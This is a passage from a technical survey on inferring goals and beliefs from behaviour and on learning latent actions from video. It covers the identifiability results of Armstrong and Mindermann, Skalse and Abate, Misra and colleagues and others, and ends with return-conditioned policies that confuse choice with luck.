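These readings look contrived, and a natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of a thing. One might expect this to favour the obvious reading, because "she wants the cart in the shed" is much shorter than a list of everything she does. But a degenerate reading doesn't need the list. We can build one from any reading that fits:

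1. Take the shortest program for that reading's planner and reward.
2. Run the planner on the reward to get the policy.
3. Add a few lines that award a point for whatever the policy does.

The result is only a few lines longer than the reading it started from, even if that reading was the simplest of all. The opposite of any reading adds just as little length, since it needs only a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward.

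The length of "a few lines" depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if these operations never add more than c to a program's length. For such a language, they prove that the degenerate readings are within c of the simplest reading's complexity, and that every reading has an opposite of nearly equal complexity. The condition is necessary because someone could design a language in which the true reading is the single character 0 and every other reading is enormously long. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but most ordinary languages need only a short loop to find the action with the highest reward, and building the right goal into a language would be another way of assuming the answer.

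Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reading people would endorse is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, mainly because it would have to specify every human bias exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner would have to reproduce that difference. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person, so choosing a single reading requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

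The conjecture is plausible for people but less so for simple agents, whose goals and habits may be easy to state. Still, the case against using simplicity to choose a goal doesn't depend on the conjecture. The proved part already shows that the right reading can be at most c simpler than the degenerate ones or its own opposite, and that difference is too small to decide between them.

Other measures of simplicity have much the same problem. Adding running time to program length leaves the indifferent reading about as simple as before, and the other two as well if the planner can inspect the reward's source code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate reading makes one of them trivial. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three readings, but not a mixture that uses one degenerate reading in some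 states and another elsewhere.

Like Locatello and colleagues' theorem about latent factors, the argument shows that some assumption is necessary but doesn't rule out every assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions needed to infer goals normative, because they concern what counts as sensible behaviour. People often agree about one another's goals, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

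Evidence from inside the agent might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are good or when they are bad. But this works only if a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and nothing in a human brain is labelled.

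### Wanting the wrong thing or believing it

An agent that walks the wrong way may want something in that direction, or may think it is the way to something else. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for the second case. They assume that a person picks each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), where Q is the long-run reward that the person expects:

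Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + γV(s')], with s' drawn from T(s'|s,a)

The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and V(s') is the value of continuing from the next state. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes T is the true dynamics and solves for R. Reddy and colleagues instead set tasks with known rewards and solve for T, which now represents the person's beliefs about what each action does. They can then use those beliefs to infer what the person wants in a new task.

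Recovering a person's beliefs takes more than one known task. If the only target is the shed, the method may infer that the person expects every action to lead straight there. Tasks with different targets make this error harder, because one set of beliefs has to fit them all. In a simulated seven-by-seven grid where the controls did not do what the user thought, the recovered beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. A method that learned rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the method of Reddy and colleagues, who connect this result with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

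They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, giving nine tasks with known goals. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. The unassisted play looked as though people underestimated gravity, and a slower version of the game explained it better than the true physics did. The assistance used this slower version to predict where the player expected each button press to take the craft, then fired whichever thruster would come closest to taking it there in the real game.

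With assistance, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Their average agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. But the assisted craft also flew 30% more slowly on average, and a slower craft is probably easier for anyone to land. The players may have known how fast the game was but been unable to keep up. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people who know the dynamics perfectly might still plan with a simplified model because the real one is too demanding. The study is therefore good evidence that the method can help players, but weaker evidence about what they believed.

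Sport offers a similar opportunity because the rules define winning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of professional tennis players that assumes the server's goal is to win the game. By also restricting the form that servers' beliefs could take, the researchers could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

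### Readings that fit anything

If neither the goal nor the beliefs are known, almost any change in the assumed goal can be offset by a change in the assumed beliefs, and vice versa. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study this case in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. Their framework is inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of explaining a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, whether or not it "really" has them.

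The central idea is the teleo-environment, an imagined environment that responds to the agent's actions and sometimes produces a success signal, which the agent may be unable to observe. An interpretation fits if the agent's behaviour maximises its chance of at least one success in that environment. The imagined environment represents what the agent supposedly believes, so it need not resemble the real one. It also contains the goal, which can't easily be separated from those beliefs. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the observer knows the environment and infers only the goal.

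McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such reading, though it may be trivial. For example, we can read a broken television as believing that it will succeed whatever it does, which makes any pattern of channel changes optimal. If a system always responds in the same way to the same history, it also has a reading in which its behaviour is the *only* optimal one, because it believes that any departure would make success impossible. Random behaviour is never the only optimal behaviour, because a mixture of actions can be optimal only if each action in it would do equally well alone. An observer therefore can't establish that something is an agent just by finding a goal that fits its behaviour, which complicates the long-running dispute over whether thermostats, and now language models, count as agents.

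Another of their examples shows how an observer who misreads an agent's goal can also misread its beliefs. At the first step, the agent either succeeds and enters environment X, which happens 90% of the time, or fails and enters environment Y. It can't tell which has happened. Action A would then bring success in X, and action B in Y. Only one success counts, so the agent has nothing left to gain in X and should always choose B. An observer who assumed that the agent cared only about succeeding from then on would conclude that it thought Y was more likely, when it gives Y a probability of 10%.

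McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot determine which readings are better, and they doubt that the reading in which any departure is fatal would often be useful. They suspect that limits on an agent's memory or reasoning will help rank readings. Their result also doesn't use the true environment, which an observer often knows something about. If the operator has walked the track many times, she is unlikely to be wrong about where the shed is, but this knowledge about her doesn't come from the record of her pushes.

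### What it takes to recover a goal

Most people who infer goals accept that they must assume something about the planner, and ask how much of the goal they can then recover. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) make the very strong assumption that the agent always acts optimally, which in their set-up means that it also plans with the correct dynamics for each environment.

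Even optimal behavior can leave an agent's goal unclear. Suppose an agent takes a shortest path through a maze to a square x and passes through y on the way. It may care only about x, or it may also get a small reward at y. A new maze can settle this if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. An agent that goes to y in that maze must value y as well.

If the experimenter can build any environment at all, Amin and Singh show that a short series of experiments is enough. Their rewards depend only on the state the agent is in, and the procedure has two stages:

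1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, to find the best state and the worst.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent.

One environment can give an agent many of these choices at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and an accuracy of 1% of the full range, about 20 experiments would be enough. They determine the reward function except for its scale and starting point, which are as harmless as the choice between metres and feet. The procedure can't rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, since an indifferent agent could make any series of choices.

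Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also tried simulated ten-by-ten mazes in which they could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

Varying the environment doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which assumes an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation. If an agent always chose what was worst for it, Amin and Singh's procedure would recover its rewards very precisely but with the sign reversed. More experiments of this kind wouldn't reveal the error, because the agent's choices would be as consistent as an optimal agent's.

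Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine what can be inferred about an agent's reward under weaker assumptions. Besides optimal agents, they consider two kinds of noisy agent. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. A maximum-causal-entropy agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

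For both noisy agents, the policy determines the reward function except for two kinds of change. The first assigns a number to each state, then changes the reward for each move by adding the discounted number of the state where it ends and subtracting the number of the state where it starts. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Neither affects how the agent would rank policies in the environment where the observer watched it. An optimal agent reveals less, because its behaviour shows which actions are best but usually not how it would rank the rest.

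The leftover ambiguity becomes serious when conditions change. Suppose there is time for one more push, the wind will blow the cart back from the shed half the time, and resting is worth 0.2. Three operators have different rewards for pushing:

| What she likes | Cart gets in | Cart blows back | Average in wind | Average in calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pushing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
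| Failure | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the wind, all three operators value a push at 0.5, so they behave identically. On a calm day, when every push gets the cart in, the operator who likes failure rests. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slight change in the dynamics can cause this problem. If success were worth −999 and failure 1,000, the average in the wind would still be 0.5, but raising the chance of success to 51% would lower it to about −19.5. We may reasonably doubt that anyone has such rewards, but ruling them out is another assumption about goals that behaviour in the wind can't test.

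Skalse and Abate also examine what happens when the assumption about the planner is wrong. The noisy models still rank policies correctly when the assumed amount of noise is wrong. For example, if the operator pushes 80% of the time in some state, the odds are 4 to 1, so under the Boltzmann model the value of pushing exceeds that of resting by ln 4, or about 1.39, when β is 1, and by half as much when β is 2. Changing β rescales every such difference but does not change the ranking of policies. The Boltzmann model can still find the *best* policies under a broader range of errors, as long as the real agent sometimes takes every action and takes its best actions most often. The model of an optimal agent is not robust to any error in the assumption about the planner.

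None of the three models is reliably robust to even a small mistake about the dynamics or the discount factor, so false beliefs are especially damaging. If Lunar Lander players think the game is slower than it is, a method that assumes they know its true speed may infer badly wrong goals, however well it models their random mistakes.

Economists have faced the same difficulty for decades in their work on dynamic discrete choice. As Rawat and Rust explain, their models assume that people choose optimally but also respond to private influences that the researcher can't see, such as a passing mood. Under a standard assumption about how these influences vary, the choices follow the same formula as those of the maximum-causal-entropy agent. Researchers therefore can't use the data to distinguish a noisy mistake from an optimal decision made for a hidden reason.

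Rawat and Rust show why both fields need further assumptions. In a world with two states and two actions, a policy consists of two numbers, the chance of pushing in each state. The explanation behind it has nine: four rewards, four probabilities describing what the agent believes its actions will do, and a discount factor. A trivial solution also always fits, with the reward for each action set to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. This solution closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy reading, even though it assumes a sensible planner.

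Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs match reality, that the discount factor is known, and that the reward for one particular action is known in every state. For instance, they might assume that a reader who stops following a serial gets zero reward from then on. Rawat and Rust warn that this last assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do under a new policy. Observing the same agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can replace the reward assumption, but the assumptions about beliefs and the discount factor are still needed.

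An inferred reward can be useful even if it isn't the true goal. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. This is strong evidence that inferred rewards can be useful on roads much like those in the data, but much weaker evidence about what the travellers wanted, since many different rewards could recommend the same routes.

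## Whether uncontrolled motion drowns out the agent's actions

The system that learned travellers' preferences from Google Maps trips had a record of every turn they took, but most video comes with no record of the agent's actions. LAPO's developers hoped that the agent's action would be the most efficient description of what changes on screen. This is often true in a video game where little else moves. But in a street, where traffic, branches and the camera also move, a short description of what changed might leave out the agent. Researchers who think ordinary structure is enough and those who want labels disagree most sharply about footage like this.

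### The largest movement fills the code

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, replaced the neural networks of a latent action model with linear functions, which let them work out exactly what training does. Let o be a list of numbers describing the present frame. The next frame is

o' = o + q + ε

where q is the change that the agent's action causes and ε (epsilon) is all other change. The inverse model computes a code z = Co + Do', and the forward model predicts Ao + Bz. Training chooses the matrices A, B, C and D to minimise the average squared error of the prediction. The code contains far fewer numbers than the frame.

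Substituting for z and o' gives the error:

prediction − o' = (A + BC + BD − I)o + (BD − I)(q + ε)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. If the changes are uncorrelated with the present frame, the cross terms average to zero and the loss is the sum of two separate squares. Nothing restricts A, so training can choose it to make the first square zero. That leaves

loss = E‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖²

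The product BD compresses the change into the few numbers of the code and then reconstructs it. The best way to do this is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. A code of k numbers records the change along the k directions in which q + ε varies most, and the loss is the variance in all the other directions. Only the sum q + ε appears in the formula, so minimising the loss does not favour the agent's part of it.

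Suppose that on a day without gusts a film shows the cart and one cloud. The operator moves the cart forwards or backwards by an amount that averages zero and has variance 1. The cloud drifts by an independent amount that also averages zero but has variance 4. With the best forward model for each code, the errors are:

| What the code holds | Numbers in the code | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
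| Push | 1 | 4 |
| Push + drift | 1 | 1.6 |
| Drift | 1 | 1 |
| Push; drift | 2 | 0 |
| Push + drift; push − drift | 2 | 0 |

Training therefore makes a one-number code record the cloud's movement. A two-number code records both movements, but it may mix them, as u and v mixed choice and luck. Even if each number records only one movement, nothing identifies which number is the operator's.

Whether a one-number code records a movement depends on how large the movement looks on screen. If the cart were closer to the camera and its movements looked three times as large, their variance would be 9 and the code would record the push.

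Zhang, Pearce and colleagues consider three kinds of ε. When the agent's action causes all the change between frames, the code captures the action completely as long as it has at least as many numbers as the action, which supports LAPO's hypothesis. Random noise of equal strength in every direction, such as camera sensor noise, does little harm because it adds the same amount of variance to each direction and so doesn't change the order of the directions by variance. In simulations with actions of eight numbers and frames of 128, noise half as strong as the agent's signal made almost no difference.

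Other agents cause more trouble because their movements, like the operator's, are concentrated in a few directions. When the others' movements had half the standard deviation of the agent's, the code recorded the agent first, and the best code length was still eight numbers. When they had twice the standard deviation, as the cloud does, the code recorded the others first, and no code length excluded them. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues suggest cleaning the data, for example by removing shaky clips. That may work well, but deciding which movement is unwanted is a form of supervision.

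Gusts obscure the operator's pushes more than clouds do because gusts move the cart. In model A, where the operator pushes 80% of the time, the pushes have variance 0.16 and the gusts 0.5. Both act along the track, so a code of any length can record only the combined movement, and the pushes contribute 24% of its variance.

### Only surprises need a code

Skilled people act on what they see, which violates the derivation's assumption that changes are uncorrelated with the present frame. Lachapelle warned that a model may ignore the code if the demonstrator's policy is deterministic. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues show that a partly predictable policy causes a milder version of the problem, in which the code may contain only the random part of the action. In their simulations, the more predictable the policy was, the less information the code contained about the action.

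The code can therefore record the cloud's drift instead of the push, even when the cloud moves less than the cart. Suppose the push has variance 1 and the drift 0.5, but 90% of the push's variance depends on where the cart is. Once the forward model accounts for the cart's position, the push has only 0.1 of its variance left, less than the drift's 0.5, so a one-number code records the cloud. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues conclude that recordings of experts may not be enough and that more exploratory behaviour would help. This is a problem for robotics, since much of the available footage shows skilled people.

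LAPO's forward model receives an earlier frame as well as the present one, so it can infer the speed of a steadily drifting cloud and needs no code for it. Background motion therefore competes with the action only when the forward model can't predict it, such as when a passer-by changes direction.

In the linear model, the code can also contain a copy of the present frame without making predictions worse, because the forward model can subtract it. This complicates the evaluation of real models. An expert's action is partly predictable from the present frame, so a probe that seems to find the action in the code may instead be predicting it from the copied frame. One remedy, from an earlier model, IGOR, applies one random crop to both frames that the inverse model sees and a different crop to the frames used for prediction. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues prove that the linear equivalent, a random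 shift, removes the copy.

### What the code takes from the next frame

*Segment to Focus* sets the strict goal that a latent action code should capture the change in the agent's own state and nothing about the change in the background. Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary training can't achieve this in the linear model when the background varies enough. As in the Ex-BMDP, ξ is the part of the state that the agent can't influence.

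The proof is by contradiction. The forward model's only inputs are the present frame and the code. The next background state, ξ', affects only the next frame, so information about ξ' can reach the forward model only through the code. Suppose the best possible code contained no information about ξ'. Changing the code can move the forward model's prediction only along a limited set of directions, and the next frame also varies with ξ' along those directions. A code that recorded the next frame's exact position along these directions would reduce the error, so the original code was not the best.

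The theorem requires the background to vary in every direction in the space of frames. The cloud does not meet this condition because it never changes the cart's position. If its drift had a variance below 1, the best one-number code would be the push alone. Lee and colleagues consider the condition natural for large video collections, which contain many kinds of background change. But the theorem shows only that some information leaks, and the amount may be tiny. Sensor noise, for example, meets the condition but did almost no harm in the simulations by Zhang, Pearce and colleagues.

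To see how much leaks in practice, Lee and colleagues ran a swap test on LAPA, a latent action model for robots. They used Bridge V2, a set of videos of a robot arm handling objects, along with edited copies in which a simulated arm of another type makes the same movements. The test has three steps:

1. Give the inverse model the original present frame and the *edited* next frame.
2. Give the forward model the original present frame and the resulting code.
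3. Compare its prediction with both versions of the next frame.

The predicted arm looked like the edited one, whereas it would have looked like the original if the code held only the movement. Lee and colleagues scored the predictions by their peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure in decibels (dB) on which a higher score means a closer match. The predictions scored 7.3 dB lower against the original next frame than in ordinary prediction, which corresponds to about five times the squared error. They scored only 1.9 dB lower against the edited next frame than the model ordinarily scored on edited videos. The model's unfamiliarity with the edited videos lowered its score by just 1.4 dB in ordinary prediction, so it can't account for most of the 7.3 dB drop.

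This is strong evidence that LAPA's code can carry the appearance of the next frame. It is weaker evidence that the background crowds out the action in ordinary footage, because real arms don't change type between frames. A code that usually holds little about appearance might hold more when the appearance suddenly changes. A simulation by Lee and colleagues is more direct evidence. As they made the background change more often, the code held more information about it, and a probe recovered the true action less accurately.

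### Why the remedies help

Lee and colleagues show that the average strength of background change is how often the background changes multiplied by how much each change alters the description of the frame. The world determines how often the background changes, while the effect of each change on the description depends on the vision encoder, the network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Raw pixels change a great deal when the light does, whereas features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, change less. A good encoder therefore has the same effect as moving the cart closer to the camera. But it may not help against every distraction, because features that pick out objects may represent a passer-by as clearly as the operator.

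Action labels help for a different reason. A motor command is the same whatever happens in the background. If a linear function of the code predicts the command accurately, then it must give nearly the same output for codes that represent the same command in front of different backgrounds. Lee and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between these outputs is at most six times the prediction error, plus three times any effect of the background on the label itself. The guarantee covers the whole code only if the label has at least as many numbers as the code. With seven motor commands and a code of 128 numbers, the background could still affect the parts of the code that the label doesn't constrain. Lee and colleagues also count optical flow as a suitable label. It should resist changes in colour and lighting, but it records background motion, such as a drifting cloud, as readily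 as the motion of a cart.

The third remedy infers the code from one version of an event and uses it to predict another version with a different background. In the linear model, under some simplifying conditions, this amounts to canonical correlation analysis, which keeps the changes most strongly correlated between the two versions. If the operator repeats the same pushes under a different sky, the pushes match perfectly and the drifts are unrelated, so a one-number code records the push even though the cloud moves more. In practice, such pairs usually come from a second camera, which films the same cloud and so can help with changes of viewpoint, but not with weather or passers-by.

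Lee and colleagues tried all three remedies on Bridge V2, training each model from scratch with five random seeds:

| Training | Closer to the edited frame (+) or the original (−) in the swap test | Share of the arm's movement that the code explains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.7 dB | 58% |
| With action labels | −4.0 dB | 88% |
| With swapped backgrounds | −3.2 dB | 64% |
| With DINOv2 features | −3.4 dB | 69% |

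All three made the prediction follow the original frame, but only labels made the arm's movement much easier to recover. Swapping changed the leak almost as much as labels did, but raised the share of movement explained by only six percentage points. This suggests that leakage was only part of why the codes missed the action. The comparison favors labels, because training on them rewarded the same ability that the probe measured. "Movement" here means only the arm's translation, since no model predicted its rotation or grip better than a constant guess.

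In another test, on a simulated running cheetah with drifting colours and camera angles, the remedies roughly tripled the resulting policy's normalised score, but only from 0.05 to between 0.15 and 0.18.

### Which lamp does the agent control?

Most of these results concern particular designs. But in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) asked what any method could learn from video. They studied a learner that first uses video to build a decoder, which sorts frames into a limited number of labels. The learner then freezes the decoder and practises a task, seeing only the labels.

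Two common methods provably work when there is no exogenous noise. Forward modelling predicts later frames from the label of the present one. Temporal contrastive learning, like permutation-contrastive learning, trains a classifier to tell real pairs of frames from mismatched ones. Both recover the agent's state from an amount of video that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The proof requires that the videos cover every state the agent can reach, that the demonstrators ignore noise, and that different states lead to distinguishable futures. The models must also be flexible enough to represent the right answer.

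With exogenous noise, these assumptions are no longer enough. The proof uses a family of very simple worlds, which one can picture as a row of d lamps:

- The agent controls one lamp, and the others flip by themselves a third of the time.
- The agent chooses 0 or 1. Its lamp ends up on if the choice matches the lamp's present state (0 for off, 1 for on), and off otherwise.
- The agent earns a reward of 1 if its lamp ends up on.
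- The demonstrator in the videos chooses 0 a third of the time and 1 two-thirds of the time, without looking at the lamps.

The agent's lamp flips when the demonstrator chooses 0, whether it is on or off, so it flips a third of the time, exactly like the others. The videos are therefore the same whichever lamp the agent controls, and a decoder trained on them has no basis for picking which lamp to track.

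To be safe, the decoder would need a separate label for each of the 2^d combinations of lamps. Misra and colleagues prove that a decoder with at most half that many labels falls short of the best possible reward by at least 1/(4d) in at least one world, no matter how much video it learns from or how long the learner practises. With ten lamps there are 1,024 combinations, and a decoder with 512 labels loses at least 0.025 out of a possible 1 in some world. If the recordings include the actions, the learner can tell which lamp responds, and two labels are enough.

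Misra and colleagues describe this as an exponential gap in the data needed, though strictly it is the number of labels that is exponential. In practice, the learner then needs more data because it has to find out separately what to do under each label, and extra video doesn't change this.

The strongest part of the argument is that the videos are identical, as in the television puzzle but with many devices instead of one. The exponential is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because it depends on treating the labels as unrelated. Ten separate on-or-off numbers carry the same information as 1,024 labels, and a learner that could use the numbers separately would soon discover which lamp responded to it. Most modern encoders produce lists of numbers. The lamps are also a worst case, since they all flip at the same rate. A second demonstrator who chose 0 more often would make one lamp flip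 more often than the rest, which is the kind of difference CRAFT is meant to detect. Misra and colleagues expect video to be enough in easier settings, such as 3D games in which the player's action predicts the next frame better than anything else.

The experiments used a maze-like grid in which the agent looks for a key, and two scenarios from the shooting game ViZDoom. The exogenous noise was ten coloured diamonds drawn over the picture, each moving along a fixed path. Forward modelling and contrastive learning both produced representations that worked without the diamonds. When the diamonds were added, contrastive learning failed completely. Forward modelling did much worse in the grid, and declined further as the diamonds grew larger or more numerous. ACRO, a method that learns to predict recorded actions from pairs of frames, had the best results across the tasks. When the diamonds instead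 jumped to random places in every frame, forward modelling did only slightly worse than without them.

Background motion mainly harms models that learn states when it is predictable, and models that learn actions when it is unpredictable, as in the linear model, where predictable motion was harmless. The difference comes from what each design compresses. In a latent action model, the forward model receives the whole present frame, so only the change has to pass through the code. The methods that Misra and colleagues tested compress the present frame itself, and keeping the position of a diamond on a fixed path helps them predict the next frame. A contrastive learner can even distinguish real pairs from mismatched ones by the diamonds alone.

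Misra and colleagues also constructed an example in which contrastive learning can't distinguish the agent's state from the noise, however little of the picture the noise affects. In the same example, forward modelling correctly picks out the agent's state as long as the noise affects less of the picture than the agent does. This is similar to the linear model, which records whatever accounts for more of the picture.

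### Codes from uncurated video

Diamonds and edited robot arms are artificial distractions, and may be harder or easier to ignore than real ones. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, trained latent action models on a large, uncurated set of YouTube videos. Their forward model predicts the features of V-JEPA 2, a video network from Meta, instead of pixels. They compared three ways of limiting the code: choosing it from a codebook, adding noise to it, and pushing most of its entries towards zero.

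The codebook worked poorly on such varied footage. When a man walked into a room, models with a codebook showed something like a blob entering, while the other two kinds showed a man. Garrido and colleagues count encoding the man's entrance as a success, because they treat anything an agent in the scene does as an action. Someone who wants to know what the person holding the camera did would count it as a failure, because the entrance is exogenous change.

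The codes also don't specify who is moving. Garrido and colleagues took the code for a man walking and applied it to a video of two people, and only the person in the matching part of the picture began to walk. When they applied the code for another man moving left to a video of a ball in flight, the ball stopped and moved left. The videos have no type of body in common, so the model learned to describe movement by its place in the picture. This helps in transferring motion between very different objects, but it is less helpful for telling an agent from its surroundings, because things in the surroundings, such as clouds, also have a place in the picture.

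Garrido and colleagues also tested whether the code copies the next frame, by joining halves of different videos to create abrupt cuts. If the code could hold the whole next frame, the cut wouldn't matter, but the prediction error at least doubled in every model. This is compatible with the swap test, because a code may be too small to hold an entirely new scene and still have room for a different robot arm. The two studies also used different models and footage.

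The best evidence that these codes still capture the agent's actions comes from planning. Garrido and colleagues trained a small network to translate a robot's commands into codes, then used the video model to plan the robot's movements. It performed about as well as V-JEPA 2-AC, a similar model trained on recorded actions, though less well than the best specialised systems. The codes can therefore represent a robot's movements, even though the model learned them entirely from YouTube videos. However, training the small network required recorded commands, and the robot videos came from a fixed camera. A second test, in navigation, used still scenes in which only the camera moved. Neither test shows whether the codes would work for a robot in a crowd.

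*DiLA* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "disentangled" latent action model that separates layout from appearance. One part of the model holds the shapes and positions needed to predict motion, and the other holds colours and textures. This separation works well. The model can combine the layout of one video with the appearance of another, and when the researchers froze the layout, all movement stopped. But layout includes the positions of things the agent doesn't control, such as clouds, so separating it from appearance doesn't isolate the agent's actions. The researchers say that DiLA doesn't separate the motions of several objects. When they transferred camera movement from navigation videos to scenes with a robot, sometimes the arm moved and sometimes the viewpoint did.

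They suggest a possible extension, which they have not tested. DiLA's training encourages a clip played backwards to have the opposite code. If a hand pushes a ball and then withdraws while the ball rolls on, the hand's movement is reversible and the ball's is not, so the code might come to represent only the hand's movement. This wouldn't remove the motion of a branch swaying back and forth, which is also reversible.

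Camera movement presents a similar difficulty. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026) tested whether latent action models help to recognise 15 kinds of camera motion. Pretraining on latent actions raised average precision by 9.2 points, even for a network that had already learned to generate video, and simple classifiers did well using the inverse model's features without further training of that model. These results confirm that the codes hold a great deal of information about the camera, which is useful for labelling footage. But the picture may change in the same way whether the camera is on someone's head, where its movement is that person's own action, or held by a bystander, where its movement is exogenous.

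*Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* combines small local changes, such as an edge shifting, into a code for everything that happened. A decoder then learns from 32 labelled trajectories which of these changes correspond to actions. On two simulated bodies with distracting backgrounds, the better of the method's two versions recovered the true actions with much less error than LAPO did. For the cart and the cloud, the same strategy would use a two-number code and a few labels to find the push within it. The drawback, as with LAOM's large codes, is that a policy has to imitate the cloud too.

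### A measurement that would decide it

A decisive test would need footage with recorded actions, substantial independent movement and natural backgrounds, but no kind of footage so far has all three. YouTube videos don't record the true actions. Bridge V2 does, but its scenes contain little independent movement. The Distracting Control Suite has both recorded actions and independent movement, but its backgrounds are artificial.

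A better test would put a robot with logged commands in a busy place, such as a station concourse. The robot would repeat the same sequences of commands at quiet and crowded times, and some commands would be random so that they couldn't be predicted from the present frame. Researchers would train latent action models with codes of several lengths on the video alone, and choose the other settings without looking at the log. They would then use the log to measure how accurately a probe recovers the commands from the codes, compared with a probe given only the present frame, and how much the code for a given command varies with the crowd.

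If ordinary structure is enough, the commands should remain easy to recover as the crowd grows, and the crowd should have little effect on the code. If uncontrolled motion drowns out the agent's actions, short codes should stop capturing the commands as the crowd grows. Longer codes might still capture them, but only by recording the crowd as well. A few labels could then identify the part of the code that describes the robot, unless the crowd was also jostling the robot.

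## Whether recorded actions keep choice apart from luck

If a robot in a crowd logs its commands, a modeller can fit the policy and the world dynamics separately, provided the model predicts each action only from what came before it. Many models also use a summary of the whole rollout, such as the total reward or a latent variable for the agent's style. That summary depends on chance events as well as the agent's choices, so using it can mix choice with luck again even when every action is recorded.

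### What a turn reveals about the light

Suppose a driver on the way home passes a junction where the light is red half the time. On green, the driver goes straight on and gets home in 4 minutes. On red, the driver turns into a side street and gets home in 6 minutes, because waiting for green would make the trip 8. An encoder assigns a code, "turned" or "went straight", to each of many such recorded trips. Because this driver turns only on red, the code reveals the colour of the light as well as the driver's choice.

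Bayes' rule shows what goes wrong. For a code z,

p(s'|s,a,z) = T(s'|s,a) × p(z|s,a,s') / p(z|s,a)

The left-hand side equals the true dynamics T only if the code is equally likely whatever happens next. As the driver approaches the junction, the true chance of a red light is 50%, but among trips coded "turned" it is 100%. A model fitted separately to each code still splits into policy terms and dynamics terms, but in its dynamics terms the code determines the color of the light.

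This does harm when someone uses the model to plan. Trips coded "went straight" took 4 minutes, so a planner that picks this code predicts a 4-minute trip, as if deciding to go straight turned the light green. The light will be red half the time, and none of the trips with this code include a red light, so they give no example of what to do at one. If the car waits, its trips will average 6 minutes, longer than the driver's average of 5.

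### High scores from lucky runs

The total reward of a rollout, called its return, causes the same trouble. Decision Transformer, a method from 2021, learns to predict each action from the history and the return that eventually followed. To get good behaviour, the user asks it for actions that go with a high return. Villaflor and colleagues show how this fails with a single choice between two actions:

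| Action | Possible rewards, equally likely | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 or −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Second | 6 or 4 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose the recorded agent chose at random. Only the first action ever earned 10, so a model asked for a return of 10 always picks it, and earns 0 on average. Trajectory Transformer, a related method, searches predicted sequences of actions and outcomes for the one with the highest return. It also picks the first action, because the search selects the lucky outcome along with the action.

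*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) uses an example with two slot machines. If one pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the recorded players chose the better machine only 10% of the time, wins on the two machines are equally common, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. However much data it has, a model conditioned on winning will therefore choose each machine half the time and win 50% of its games instead of 90%.

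A deterministic world has no luck to confuse with skill. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof that conditioning on returns finds the best policy only under strong assumptions, including nearly deterministic dynamics. *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search* (2026) reports the same "optimism bias" in planners built on diffusion models, so the problem is not limited to transformers.

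### Separate codes for the driver and the traffic

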